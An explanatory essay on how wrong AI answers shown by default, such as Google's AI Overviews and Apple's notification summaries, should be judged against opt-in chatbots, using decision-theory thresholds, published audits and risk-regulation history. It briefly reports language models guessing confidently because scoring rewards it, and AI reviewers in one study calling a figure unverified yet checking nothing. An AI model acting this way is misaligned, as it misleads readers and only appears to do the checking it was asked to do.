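# Acceptable error rates for AI answers built into search engines and operating systems

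## AI answers that appear without being requested

Search engines and phones now show people unrequested answers written by artificial intelligence (AI). The most widespread example is Google's AI Overview, a summary with links to web pages that appears above the search results. Someone who types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" into Google may be looking for a page from a food-safety agency, but quite often she reads an AI answer of several sentences before she reaches any page.

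Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can both give wrong answers. ChatGPT is an opt-in assistant, meaning that people use it only after choosing to open, install or enable it. AI Overviews are a default feature, meaning one that is active unless the user turns it off, or that the user cannot turn off at all. A feature's tolerable error rate is the highest error rate at which showing its answers is still better than not showing them. The question is whether that rate should be lower for default features than for opt-in assistants, and by how much.

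Google introduced the AI Overview in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment in Search Labs, its test programme, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026), a guide from the online advertising trade publication PPC Land. A year later Google gave it its present name and launched it in the United States. It was available in 200 countries by May 2025, and France followed in July 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) puts its reach at more than two billion people.

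### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google has described the process in a March 2025 policy paper, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, and in a November 2026 technical page, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Much of the technical detail below comes from the November page as quoted in Schwartz's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026).

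Google first decides whether to show an overview at all. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of all searches and on 64.7% of those that were questions. According to the policy paper, an overview must add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems must have "high confidence" in the quality of the response. Google also tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, may leave them out for breaking news, and limits them in "data voids", which are subjects with little good material on the web. In all these cases the system abstains, showing only the ordinary results. Google gives no figure for "high confidence" in the paper, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the phrase means one expected error in ten answers or one in ten thousand.

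Google's advertising documentation, as PPC Land summarises it, describes the typical trigger for an AI overview as a query with no single right answer. This makes error rates harder to define. For example, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) advises eating refrigerated rice within a day, while US government guidance allows three to four days for leftovers in general. An overview that gives only the American figure would count as an error under the NHS advice but not under the US guidance.

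In the next step, retrieval, Google's systems check the ranked search results for relevance and pass snippets from them to a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For the rice question, these might cover reheating or food poisoning from rice. Because a snippet is only part of a page, the model may never receive a warning that appears further down. Related searches also bring in pages that the original search did not rank highly, so a reader who scrolls down to the ordinary results to check the answer may not find the page it came from.

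The model then combines this material from several pages into new text, so an AI Overview can contain sentences that appear on none of them. Featured snippets, the older answer boxes in Google Search, can be out of date or out of context, but they copy a passage word for word from a single page.

The model then cites and links to pages that support the information in its response, a step that Google calls "corroboration". Schwartz quotes Google as balancing relevance and quality signals against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources, so design partly determines which links the reader sees.

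Google's systems check a response before displaying it. Google says these checks are meant to ensure that responses and links are accurate, and it also evaluates responses on a continuing basis. According to the 2025 policy paper, the SafeSearch filter for explicit material applies to overviews as it does to other results, and other systems block spam and content that breaks Google's rules. For "Your Money or Your Life" searches, where bad information could damage someone's health or finances, Google claims to set "an even higher bar" for the reliability of supporting sources. Many of these overviews also advise the reader to consult an expert or verify the information.

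Most of this policy concerns whether good web pages support the answer, rather than whether the answer is true. In the best-known failure of AI Overviews, days after the American launch in May 2024, one overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, an idea from an old forum post. Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, attributed the failures of that period to misread queries, missed nuance and data voids, not to the model inventing things. If she was right, checking only that some page supported the claim would not have stopped the glue suggestion. Checking the quality of the page might have, and Google's later restrictions on satire and data voids are checks of that kind.

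### Current settings in search and on phones

Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls AI Overviews a core Search feature and states that core features cannot be turned off. As an alternative, it offers the Web filter, which users can select after a search to see only text links.

Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, recommends two less tedious ways to avoid the overviews. Adding "-ai" to a search removes the overview, but users must type it each time. Alternatively, they can make the Web filter the default in Google's Chrome browser by adding a custom search engine in the settings and pasting in a line of code. After doing this, Corbett lost top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the use of the search bar as a calculator. Few people who merely find the overviews irritating are likely to change this setting.

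Website owners have more control than readers do. PPC Land reports that since July 2026 owners have had a documented setting that excludes their whole site from Google's AI answers, and that Google built this setting in response to a requirement from Britain's competition regulator.

Los Angeles school officials have disabled Google's AI summaries on school-issued devices, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), so institutions have some way to turn them off. But *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) explains that Google plans to cut off Search for schools that refuse AI Overviews. Google says it is giving schools "more choice, not less", and that the AI features will guide students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers to schoolwork. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search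 controversy?* (Merod, 2026) describes growing pushback from district leaders and policymakers. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) argues that Google could trivially easily provide an AI-free search. The Web filter suggests that this is right about the engineering, and that the lack of a permanent switch is a product decision.

On phones, the nearest counterpart is the notification summary. On recent iPhones, Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, can condense a message or a stack of alerts from one app into a line or two on the lock screen. With iOS 18.3 in January 2025, Apple began turning Apple Intelligence on automatically for people who set up or updated a supported iPhone, and suspended the summaries for news apps. Users could turn off Apple Intelligence entirely under "Apple Intelligence & Siri" in the phone's settings,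 or turn off only the summaries, for all apps or particular ones, under "Notifications". With iOS 26, later that year, Apple moved towards asking first by adding a set-up screen that invited people to choose which categories of app they wanted summarised.

Siri AI, the rebuilt voice assistant that Apple released with iOS 27 in September 2026, is harder to classify because it comes with the phone but answers only when asked. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, writes that its advantages over rival assistants are that it is built into the device, has a store of personal context about the user, and can act on and fetch data from the apps people already use. If Apple has kept the arrangement it introduced in 2025, Siri AI is active on a supported phone until the owner turns it off in the "Apple Intelligence & Siri" menu. Viticci considers its underlying models subpar next to the competition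 and would not use it in place of ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual query. People may well use it anyway because it is already on their phones.

### Degrees of choice

The distinction between default and opt-in is too coarse, because products use at least four arrangements and a single product can move between them within a year or two.

| Degree of choice | What the person does | Example | How to avoid the answer |
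|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by the user | Goes to the assistant and asks | ChatGPT, Siri AI | Do not ask |
| Offered | Accepts or declines an invitation | Notification summaries at set-up in iOS 26 | Decline |
| On by default | Nothing | Notification summaries in iOS 18.3 | Change a setting once |
| Impossible to disable | Nothing | AI Overviews | Use a filter or "-ai" with each search, or reconfigure the browser |

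In March 2025, Google introduced AI Mode, a conversational form of search that people reach through a separate tab. Google wrote in the policy paper that "AI Mode won't always get it right" and gave this as the reason for starting it as an opt-in experiment. Google also warns on its help page for AI Overviews that they "can and will make mistakes", but users have no switch to turn them off.

Differences between the products partly explain why Google made AI Mode opt-in at first but showed AI Overviews to people who hadn't requested them. AI Mode was new in 2025, whereas AI Overviews had already spent a year in Search Labs. AI Mode was also meant to answer far more searches, and harder ones, while overviews appeared only where Google had high confidence in them. Google attributed this difference in scope to AI Mode's more advanced models, though it could also be read as a stricter standard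 for unrequested answers. Still, Google's reasoning for the opt-in stage is hard to confine to new products. If the likelihood of mistakes is a reason to let people choose, it remains one for as long as mistakes are common enough to matter.

### Kinds of error and ways of counting them

An error rate means little without a definition of error. Four kinds of error matter here, and the rice question can illustrate all of them.

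- A wrong fact is a false statement, for example that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge.
- An unsupported claim is one that the pages cited for it do not back. It may still be true. If the overview gives three to four days and links to a recipe that never mentions storage, the claim is unsupported, although US guidance agrees with it.
- A harmful omission leaves out something the reader needs in order to act safely. The overview might give a correct storage time and fail to mention that rice should go into the fridge within an hour or two of cooking, because bacteria can otherwise produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy.
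- A misattribution credits a statement to a source that did not make it, such as "the NHS advises four days".

A wrong fact may come straight from a bad page, while misattributions arise when the system writes the answer or links its sources. Omissions can begin as early as retrieval, if the retrieved snippet ends before a warning on the page. They are also the easiest of these errors to miss in an audit, because an auditor who checks each claim in the answer can find them all correct and not notice what was left out.

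The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of claims are wrong, each overview contains eight claims, 15% of searches produce an overview, and a person makes 100 searches a month. She then sees 15 overviews containing 120 claims. If errors are independent, the same system has an error rate of 2% per claim, about 15% per overview and about 2.2% per search, and she has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one wrong claim in a month.

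| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | Assumed | 2% |
| Answers with at least one wrong claim | 1 − 0.98⁸ | 15% |
| Searches that lead to such an answer | 0.15 × 15% | 2.2% |
| Users who see at least one in a month | 1 − 0.98¹²⁰ | 91% |

Errors within an answer are probably not independent, because a system that misreads the question is likely to get most of its answer wrong. If every wrong claim appeared in an answer that was entirely wrong, only 2% of answers would contain an error, and about 26% of users would see one in a month. Real systems presumably fall between this extreme and full independence.

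Published figures for AI Overviews differ by far more than this. In May 2024 Reid reported fewer than one violation of Google's content policies per seven million unique queries that showed an overview. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported. Both figures can be correct because Reid counted breaches of rules about unacceptable content, and a bland, false statement about rice would not ordinarily be one. She also counted each unique query once, so a search that millions of people make has the same weight as a search that one person makes.

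The share of answers that contain a serious error is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe an overview. The share of searches that produce such an answer is the right figure for judging the total effect on the public, but it makes a system that rarely shows an answer look more reliable than it is. The total effect can be large even at low rates. *Google Search*, a safety assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation concerned with children and media, cites an estimate of 14 billion Google searches a day. At that volume, one harmful answer in every 10,000 searches would come to 1.4 million harmful answers a day.

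### What could justify a stricter standard

Audience size is no longer a strong reason to hold default features to a lower error rate than chatbots, though the argument was plausible when few people used chatbots. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026 reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land puts AI Mode, which people also open deliberately, at more than a billion a month. These counts cover different periods and are not exactly comparable with the two billion for AI Overviews. But a limit based on audience size would be almost as strict for ChatGPT as for Google Search. Any difference in standard has to rest on choice, on awareness, or on how easily people can check what they read.

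Choice is the most obvious of these and perhaps the weakest by itself. Google could reply that people choose to use its search engine and are free to use another. That is somewhat persuasive for adults at home but hardly applies to a pupil on a school laptop. Someone who opens ChatGPT has agreed to read an AI's answer but seldom has any idea how often it is wrong, so that consent is limited too. Showing AI answers by default clearly changes who gets them. They reach people who would never have opened an assistant, and they also reach children. Common Sense Media reports that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results.

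People who open a chatbot know that they are talking to a machine, whereas Xu and colleagues point out that readers of AI Overviews may not realise that AI wrote them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google moves AI Overviews for brand searches out of the main results* that, for searches on brands such as Apple and Coca-Cola, Google has moved the AI text to the right-hand column, where its knowledge panels used to be. The move gives the ordinary results first place, which should help, but it could also add to the confusion because regular users are used to finding a box of facts in that column.

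How easily a user can check an AI answer does not depend on whether she requested it. A notification summary arrives unrequested, but the original message is one tap away. An AI Overview comes with links and a page of ordinary results, while a spoken reply from an assistant that the user deliberately called on may come with nothing to click. Google advises users to check important information in more than one place and to open the supporting links. A person who did this every time would be well protected against errors, but would lose most of the time the overview was supposed to save.

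## How a tolerable error rate can be calculated

The tolerable error rate for an AI answer can be fairly high if a right answer helps a lot and a wrong one does little damage. If the reader would have done nearly as well without the answer, it may not be worth showing even if it is very rarely wrong. A short formula from decision theory combines these considerations.

### The rule for showing an answer

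Let p be the probability that an answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one, and v the value of the ordinary results without any AI answer. The unit for b, c and v can be minutes, money or anything else, because only their ratios matter. Showing the answer has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)c, and leaving it out has a value of v. A search engine should therefore show the answer when

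pb − (1 − p)c > v

which rearranges to

p > (c + v) / (b + c).

Suppose a right answer provides b = 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one does c = 9 units of harm, so that one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones. The tolerable error rate is (b − v)/(b + c), where v is the value of what the reader would have without the AI answer. If the reader has nothing else to go on, v is 0 and the tolerable error rate is 10%, so the answer must be at least 90% likely to be right. If the ordinary search results are worth half as much as a right AI answer, v is 0.5, the tolerable error rate falls to 5%, and the required likelihood rises to 95%. These inputs are illustrative, and changing them can change the limit a great deal.

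| Cost of a wrong answer (a right one is worth 1) | Nothing to fall back on (v = 0) | Useful fallback (v = 0.5) | Fallback nearly as good (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The fallback gives a reason, independent of consent, for holding many default features to a stricter limit. A chatbot that declines to answer leaves the user with nothing until she looks elsewhere, whereas the links under an AI Overview and the message behind a notification summary are there anyway. Reading the message takes only a few seconds, so v is close to b for the summary. Even a small error rate then makes the summary worse than none. The chatbot user could also have gone to a search engine, so her v is not really zero, but she made that comparison herself before she opened the chatbot.

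Ordinary results also contain errors, and v has to account for them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that the audit it covers did not test whether people would have found better answers in the traditional results. Where the links are poor, v is low and may be negative, so an overview with a fairly high error rate could still be an improvement.

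The threshold applies to each answer separately. Suppose a system is 99% likely to be right on half of its answers and 85% likely on the other half. Its average of 92% clears a 90% threshold, but it should not show the weaker half. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a published average whether a company is withholding its doubtful answers, which is the rule's main requirement.

### Confidence targets for language models

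The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and refusals in 1957 and 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to language models, the kind of AI behind both chatbots and AI Overviews. It argues that models make things up partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten well-known tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

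Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the show-or-abstain rule with b = 1, v = 0 and c = t/(1 − t), which makes the threshold t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%, as in the example above. For 75%, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, which the same researchers use in their later work.

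That later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty and gives the model t points for abstaining. In the rule, this means c = 0 and v = t, which gives the same threshold. The value of a fallback can likewise be converted into a larger penalty. With c = 9 and v = 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from every outcome and rescaling gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −19 for a wrong one. Decent search results below the overview therefore raise the threshold about as much as doubling the penalty for a mistake would.

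Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four leading models, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and often obscure factual questions. Although the instructions stated the scoring, all four models scored below zero at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A company that uses a model's own confidence to decide when to show an answer would need to check that this confidence is accurate.

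The researchers got better results by having each model answer twice, asking it whether the two answers agreed, and withholding the answer if they did not. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Giving up 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, even with no fallback. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this trade. Even with the precaution, about 13% of the answers the model gave were wrong, which is over the 10% limit in the example.

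Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model may search and still not find a conclusive answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because the answers to some questions are unavailable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

### Adjusting for readers who do not check

So far, c has been the cost of any wrong answer, which assumes that every reader believes it. But some readers notice the mistake or check the answer elsewhere. If e is the error rate and k is the share of errors that readers catch, the share of answers that are wrong and not caught is e(1 − k).

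Suppose that 10% of an opt-in assistant's answers are wrong and that its users catch half of these errors. Then 5% of its answers mislead someone. If readers of a default feature catch only 5% of errors, its error rate must be at most 5% ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, for it to mislead people no more often than the assistant does. These catch rates are also illustrative, but browsing records and surveys give some idea of how often people really check.

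Even if default readers caught no errors, the limit would be 5%, so with these figures a difference in checking can at most halve the tolerable error rate. The result also depends more on how many errors opt-in users catch than on how many default readers catch. If opt-in users catch only 10% of errors, the limit for the default feature is about 9.5%, barely lower than the opt-in limit. Anyone who argues for a much stricter limit because of misplaced trust therefore has to show that people who open a chatbot are considerably more careful, not just that readers of overviews are careless.

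If a caught error does no harm and brings no benefit, the tolerable error rate is (b − v)/(b + (1 − k)c), where b is the benefit of a correct answer, v is the value of the fallback, k is the share of errors caught by checking, and c is the harm from an uncaught error. With b = 1, c = 9 and, for example, v = 0.5, the limit is 5% if checking catches no errors and about 9% if it catches half.

| | Readers catch 50% of errors | Readers catch 5% of errors |
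|---|---|---|
| Nothing to fall back on (v = 0) | 18.2% | 10.5% |
| Useful fallback (v = 0.5) | 9.1% | 5.2% |

On these assumptions, a chatbot with careful users could be wrong about three and a half times as often as an overview with trusting readers. The formula slightly overstates the error rate that careful users can tolerate, because it leaves out the time they spend checking correct answers.

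### Millions of errors an hour

Reports about AI Overviews often multiply an error rate by the number of Google searches. In April 2026 the *New York Times* published an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, which tested overviews on the SimpleQA questions and found about nine in ten accurate. *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, published by beSpacific, quotes the newspaper's estimate of "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", which combines Oumi's result with more than five trillion searches a year. TechSpot put the figure at more than 57 million an hour.

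The figure of 57 million wrong overviews an hour is almost certainly too high. It is 10% of all Google searches (five trillion a year, or 571 million an hour), so it assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of searches. At that rate, Google shows about 78 million overviews an hour, and about 7 million of them would be wrong at Oumi's most recent error rate of 9%. This lower estimate still assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) says the hourly figures are hard to determine.

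Seven million errors an hour is a startling number, but the same hour would contain 71 million right answers. The number of users multiplies the benefits, the harms and the value of the fallback equally, so it does not affect the tolerable error rate. If that rate is 10% for a search engine with a thousand users, it is also 10% for one with two billion, provided that the users and their questions are similar. Scale makes it more important to know whether Google is above or below the limit, but does not by itself lower the limit.

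Large scale can matter indirectly, however, for example because the same error may reach everyone who asks a common question. If a thousand voters each misremember when the polls close, most have a neighbour who knows the right time, but if they all read the same wrong time in an overview, the neighbours are wrong too. The harm can then grow faster than the number of people misled, but Google can also find a shared error more easily and correct it for everybody at once.

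Rare but severe harm is another. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 100 million leads to a death. A small service with a million answers a year would expect one death in a century and could easily leave the risk out of its estimate of c. Google, with about 685 billion overviews a year, would expect nearly 7,000 deaths a year. The expected harm per answer is the same, so the small service's estimate would be wrong too, but the omission would be inexcusable at Google's size.

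Preventing errors also costs less per answer as a service grows. If a review programme costs $10 million a year and lowers the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, a service that gives a billion answers a year pays $10 for each error avoided, while Google would pay about 1.5 cents. The cost of proving that a system is accurate is likewise spread over more answers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, uses the standard statistical result that an auditor needs about 3/q checked answers, all of them right, to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than q. For a rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 answers, however many people use the product. These savings justify demanding more of a large company than of a small one, although they bear more on how accurate a large company can afford to make its answers than on the point at which answers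 stop being worth showing.

These considerations also apply to ChatGPT, but only a default feature has users who would not have chosen it. Suppose that 40% of searchers would switch overviews on if asked, and that for them the links alone are worth 0.5. The other 60% are good at searching or dislike the summaries, and for them the links are worth 0.9. With b = 1 and c = 9, the highest tolerable error rate for an opt-in overview is 5%. For an overview that everybody sees, the average gain over the links falls from 0.5 to 0.26, and the limit falls to 2.6%. For a person who gets more from the links than from a correct overview, no error rate is tolerable. The calculation assumes that people who would not opt in have less to gain, but some of them may just never find the setting, and a default helps them.

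### Averages that hide the dangerous answers

An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group of searches. Suppose 1% of queries are high-stakes, and the system gets 20% of those and 8% of the rest wrong. The average is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 8%, or 8.1%. If the high-stakes error rate doubled to 40%, the average would rise only to 8.3%. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about ten high-stakes ones, and its margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, so an auditor could not detect the change.

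Errors on those queries also do more harm. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9 on an ordinary query and −99 on a high-stakes one, and there is no fallback. The average score is then 0.92 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20, for an ordinary answer and 0.80 − 0.20 × 99, or −19, for a high-stakes one. Weighted by frequency, ordinary queries contribute 0.198 and high-stakes queries −0.190, so one query in a hundred cancels nearly all the benefit from the other ninety-nine. Abstaining on that one query would help far more than any likely improvement in the average error rate. Separate limits for different kinds of question therefore make more sense than a single figure.

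### Warnings when errors are rare

Companies can also show a doubtful answer with a warning. How useful the warning is depends on the base rate of errors, as it does in medical screening. If a detector flags a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, and the error rate is e, then the predictive value of a flag, meaning the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, is

se / (se + f(1 − e)).

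Take a detector that flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and give it 10,000 answers.

| | Error rate 9% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 455 of 9,100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are correct | 64% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but once errors are rare, about five warnings in six are false alarms, and readers who notice this may stop paying attention to them. To keep the predictive value at 64% with a 1% error rate, the detector would have to flag only about 0.5% of right answers instead of 5%. Google's standing notice that AI responses may include mistakes, which The Decoder says appears under every response, is like a detector that flags every answer. Its predictive value equals the error rate, and it doesn't help readers decide which answer to doubt.

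A detector's flags may be a good reason to withhold answers even if they make poor warnings. At a 1% error rate, a flagged answer is about 85% likely to be right, which is below the 90% threshold from the first example, so the search engine should withhold it and show the links. This would withhold 495 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and reduce the error rate among the remaining answers from 1% to about 0.1%.

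### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Readers are also worse at spotting rare errors. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) established the underlying effect with people who searched a series of images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same pattern among expert readers of mammograms.

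Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who keep finding nothing may give up sooner on each image, or become more willing to assume that nothing is there. Some misses seem to be hasty responses that people correct if they get a second chance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was easy, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

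Lower error rates are usually still worthwhile despite this. In the 2005 experiment, people missed a target in 3.5% of all images when targets were common (7% of 50%) and in 0.3% when they were rare (30% of 1%), so making targets 50 times rarer made misses about 12 times rarer. Data from a mobile game about airport baggage are less encouraging. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If these cut-offs were the actual frequencies, players would have missed the rarer and the more common items in about the same share of bags, roughly one in a thousand. All these experiments used pictures, and the effect may be larger or smaller when people check a paragraph for a false claim.

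Lijo reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which people check for exactly as long as checking is worthwhile. In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average. Checking is not worthwhile below a break-even error rate, q†, which equals κ divided by the difference between the minutes lost to a missed error and the minutes needed to repair one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. Above that rate the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), which is about 12 minutes at a 10% error rate and less than one minute at 1%. In both cases 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking, so the more accurate system saves the checker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

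For answers in search results, this suggests that better accuracy benefits careless readers most. Someone who never checks an overview gets the full benefit of a lower error rate, while a careful chatbot user may respond to a better model by checking less. By the same reasoning, not checking seems reasonable for many searches. If it takes a minute to find a mistake and the mistake would waste 20 minutes, checking saves time on average only when more than 5% of answers are wrong.

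People can lose time by misjudging the error rate. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks a system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone who thinks the system is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. These figures hold when the true error rate is well above break-even.

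Lijo tested the effect of too much trust, but used AI models rather than people as reviewers. Each reviewer checked a brief containing nine figures on company finances and could look up the originals in official filings. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Errors appeared in 30% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew this rate let no errors through. Reviewers who had been told the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of their briefs. The skipped lookups explain the whole difference, because whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed an error, they corrected it.

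The paper does not directly address human readers, and its test had too few errors at low rates to show whether reviewers overlook rare ones. One result is relevant to disclaimers. In one version of the test, Lijo also instructed the reviewers to treat claims about the system's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but then did not check anything.

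## Safety limits for risks that people did not choose

The formula for a tolerable error rate needs an estimate of the harm a wrong answer does, and nobody has a reliable one for AI Overviews. Regulators of factories, aircraft and vaccines have also had to set limits with incomplete information, and some set stricter limits for risks that people did not choose. The best-known estimate is that people accept a thousand times as much risk when they choose it, but this is based on very little data.

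### Starr's factor of a thousand

The American engineer Chauncey Starr published the estimate in his 1969 *Science* article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He wanted to infer from past behaviour how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. According to *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), he assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths people put up with, and that these patterns last long enough to guide future decisions.

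For each activity, Starr estimated the yearly benefit per person in dollars and the number of deaths per hour of exposure. He valued voluntary activities, such as hunting and smoking, by what participants spent on them, and involuntary ones by what they added to people's incomes. At the same level of benefit, voluntary activities were about a thousand times riskier than involuntary ones. Within each group, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

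Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and got different curves. The involuntary group had only four members: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. Across the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. Curves this different cross, so there is no single ratio between them. If voluntary risks were a thousand times higher at one level of benefit, they would be only about 50 times higher at twice that level.

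The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen derived about $100 from the output of the utilities industry. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk of electricity by a factor of a thousand, which is as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical ratio was speculative, although they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it.

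Starr also treated participation in an activity as evidence that people accept its risk. Otway and Cohen note that participation in car travel rose about sevenfold while real disposable income rose about fourfold, so people may have started driving because they could afford cars. Use of AI Overviews is similarly poor evidence that people accept their error rate, because people cannot switch them off.

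### Asking people about risk directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants also said how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They then rated each one on nine attributes, including how voluntary, controllable, new and dreaded its risk was.

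Participants called the existing risk too high in about half of all judgements, which is a problem for a method that infers acceptable risk from existing risk. They allowed more risk for more beneficial activities, but the correlation was weak, at 0.3 to 0.4. The nine attributes largely reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covered risks that are catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening. Unfamiliarity covered risks that are involuntary, new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. Someone who objects to an involuntary risk may therefore object partly because it is new or poorly understood.

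*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, but involuntariness had become more closely associated with dread and lack of control. Participants mostly rated the same risks as involuntary and uncontrollable, with a correlation of 0.8. They placed two of Starr's involuntary risks, motor vehicles and commercial aviation, on the voluntary side of the scale.

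Some of the answers contradict the idea that people tolerate more risk when they choose it. Participants rated skiing as the most voluntary activity, yet wanted it to be 7 to 12 times safer. They rated pesticides as less voluntary than anything except nuclear power, yet accepted roughly the present risk. These averages come from small groups in which a few extreme answers have a large effect, so they are weak evidence about skiing. But if people accepted a fixed multiple of risk for activities they chose, that pattern should have appeared even in data like these, and it did not.

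For AI answers, the surveys suggest that it matters whether readers know about the risk and can control it, as well as whether they asked for the answer. A clear AI label and a working off switch would make an AI Overview more like a voluntary risk, even for people who never asked for the overview.

### British limits for workers and the public

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, distinguishes between people who accept a risk and people who have one imposed on them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and sets rough boundaries between these categories by an individual's yearly risk of death.

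| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, a difference far smaller than Starr's factor of a thousand. HSE explains the difference by saying that people may take large risks voluntarily but are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and they can hardly control, unless they consider those risks negligible. That exception fits the lower boundary, which is the same for both groups. But lack of choice probably doesn't account for the whole factor of ten, because workers are also paid and usually trained, and the people living near a chemical plant include children and the sick.

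A risk between the two boundaries is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* repeats this condition for sites with major chemical hazards. The condition is stricter than the rule for showing an answer, which lets a search engine show anything that clears the threshold. Under HSE's approach, a search engine with an error rate below the limit would still have to add a check that removed many of the remaining errors at little cost.

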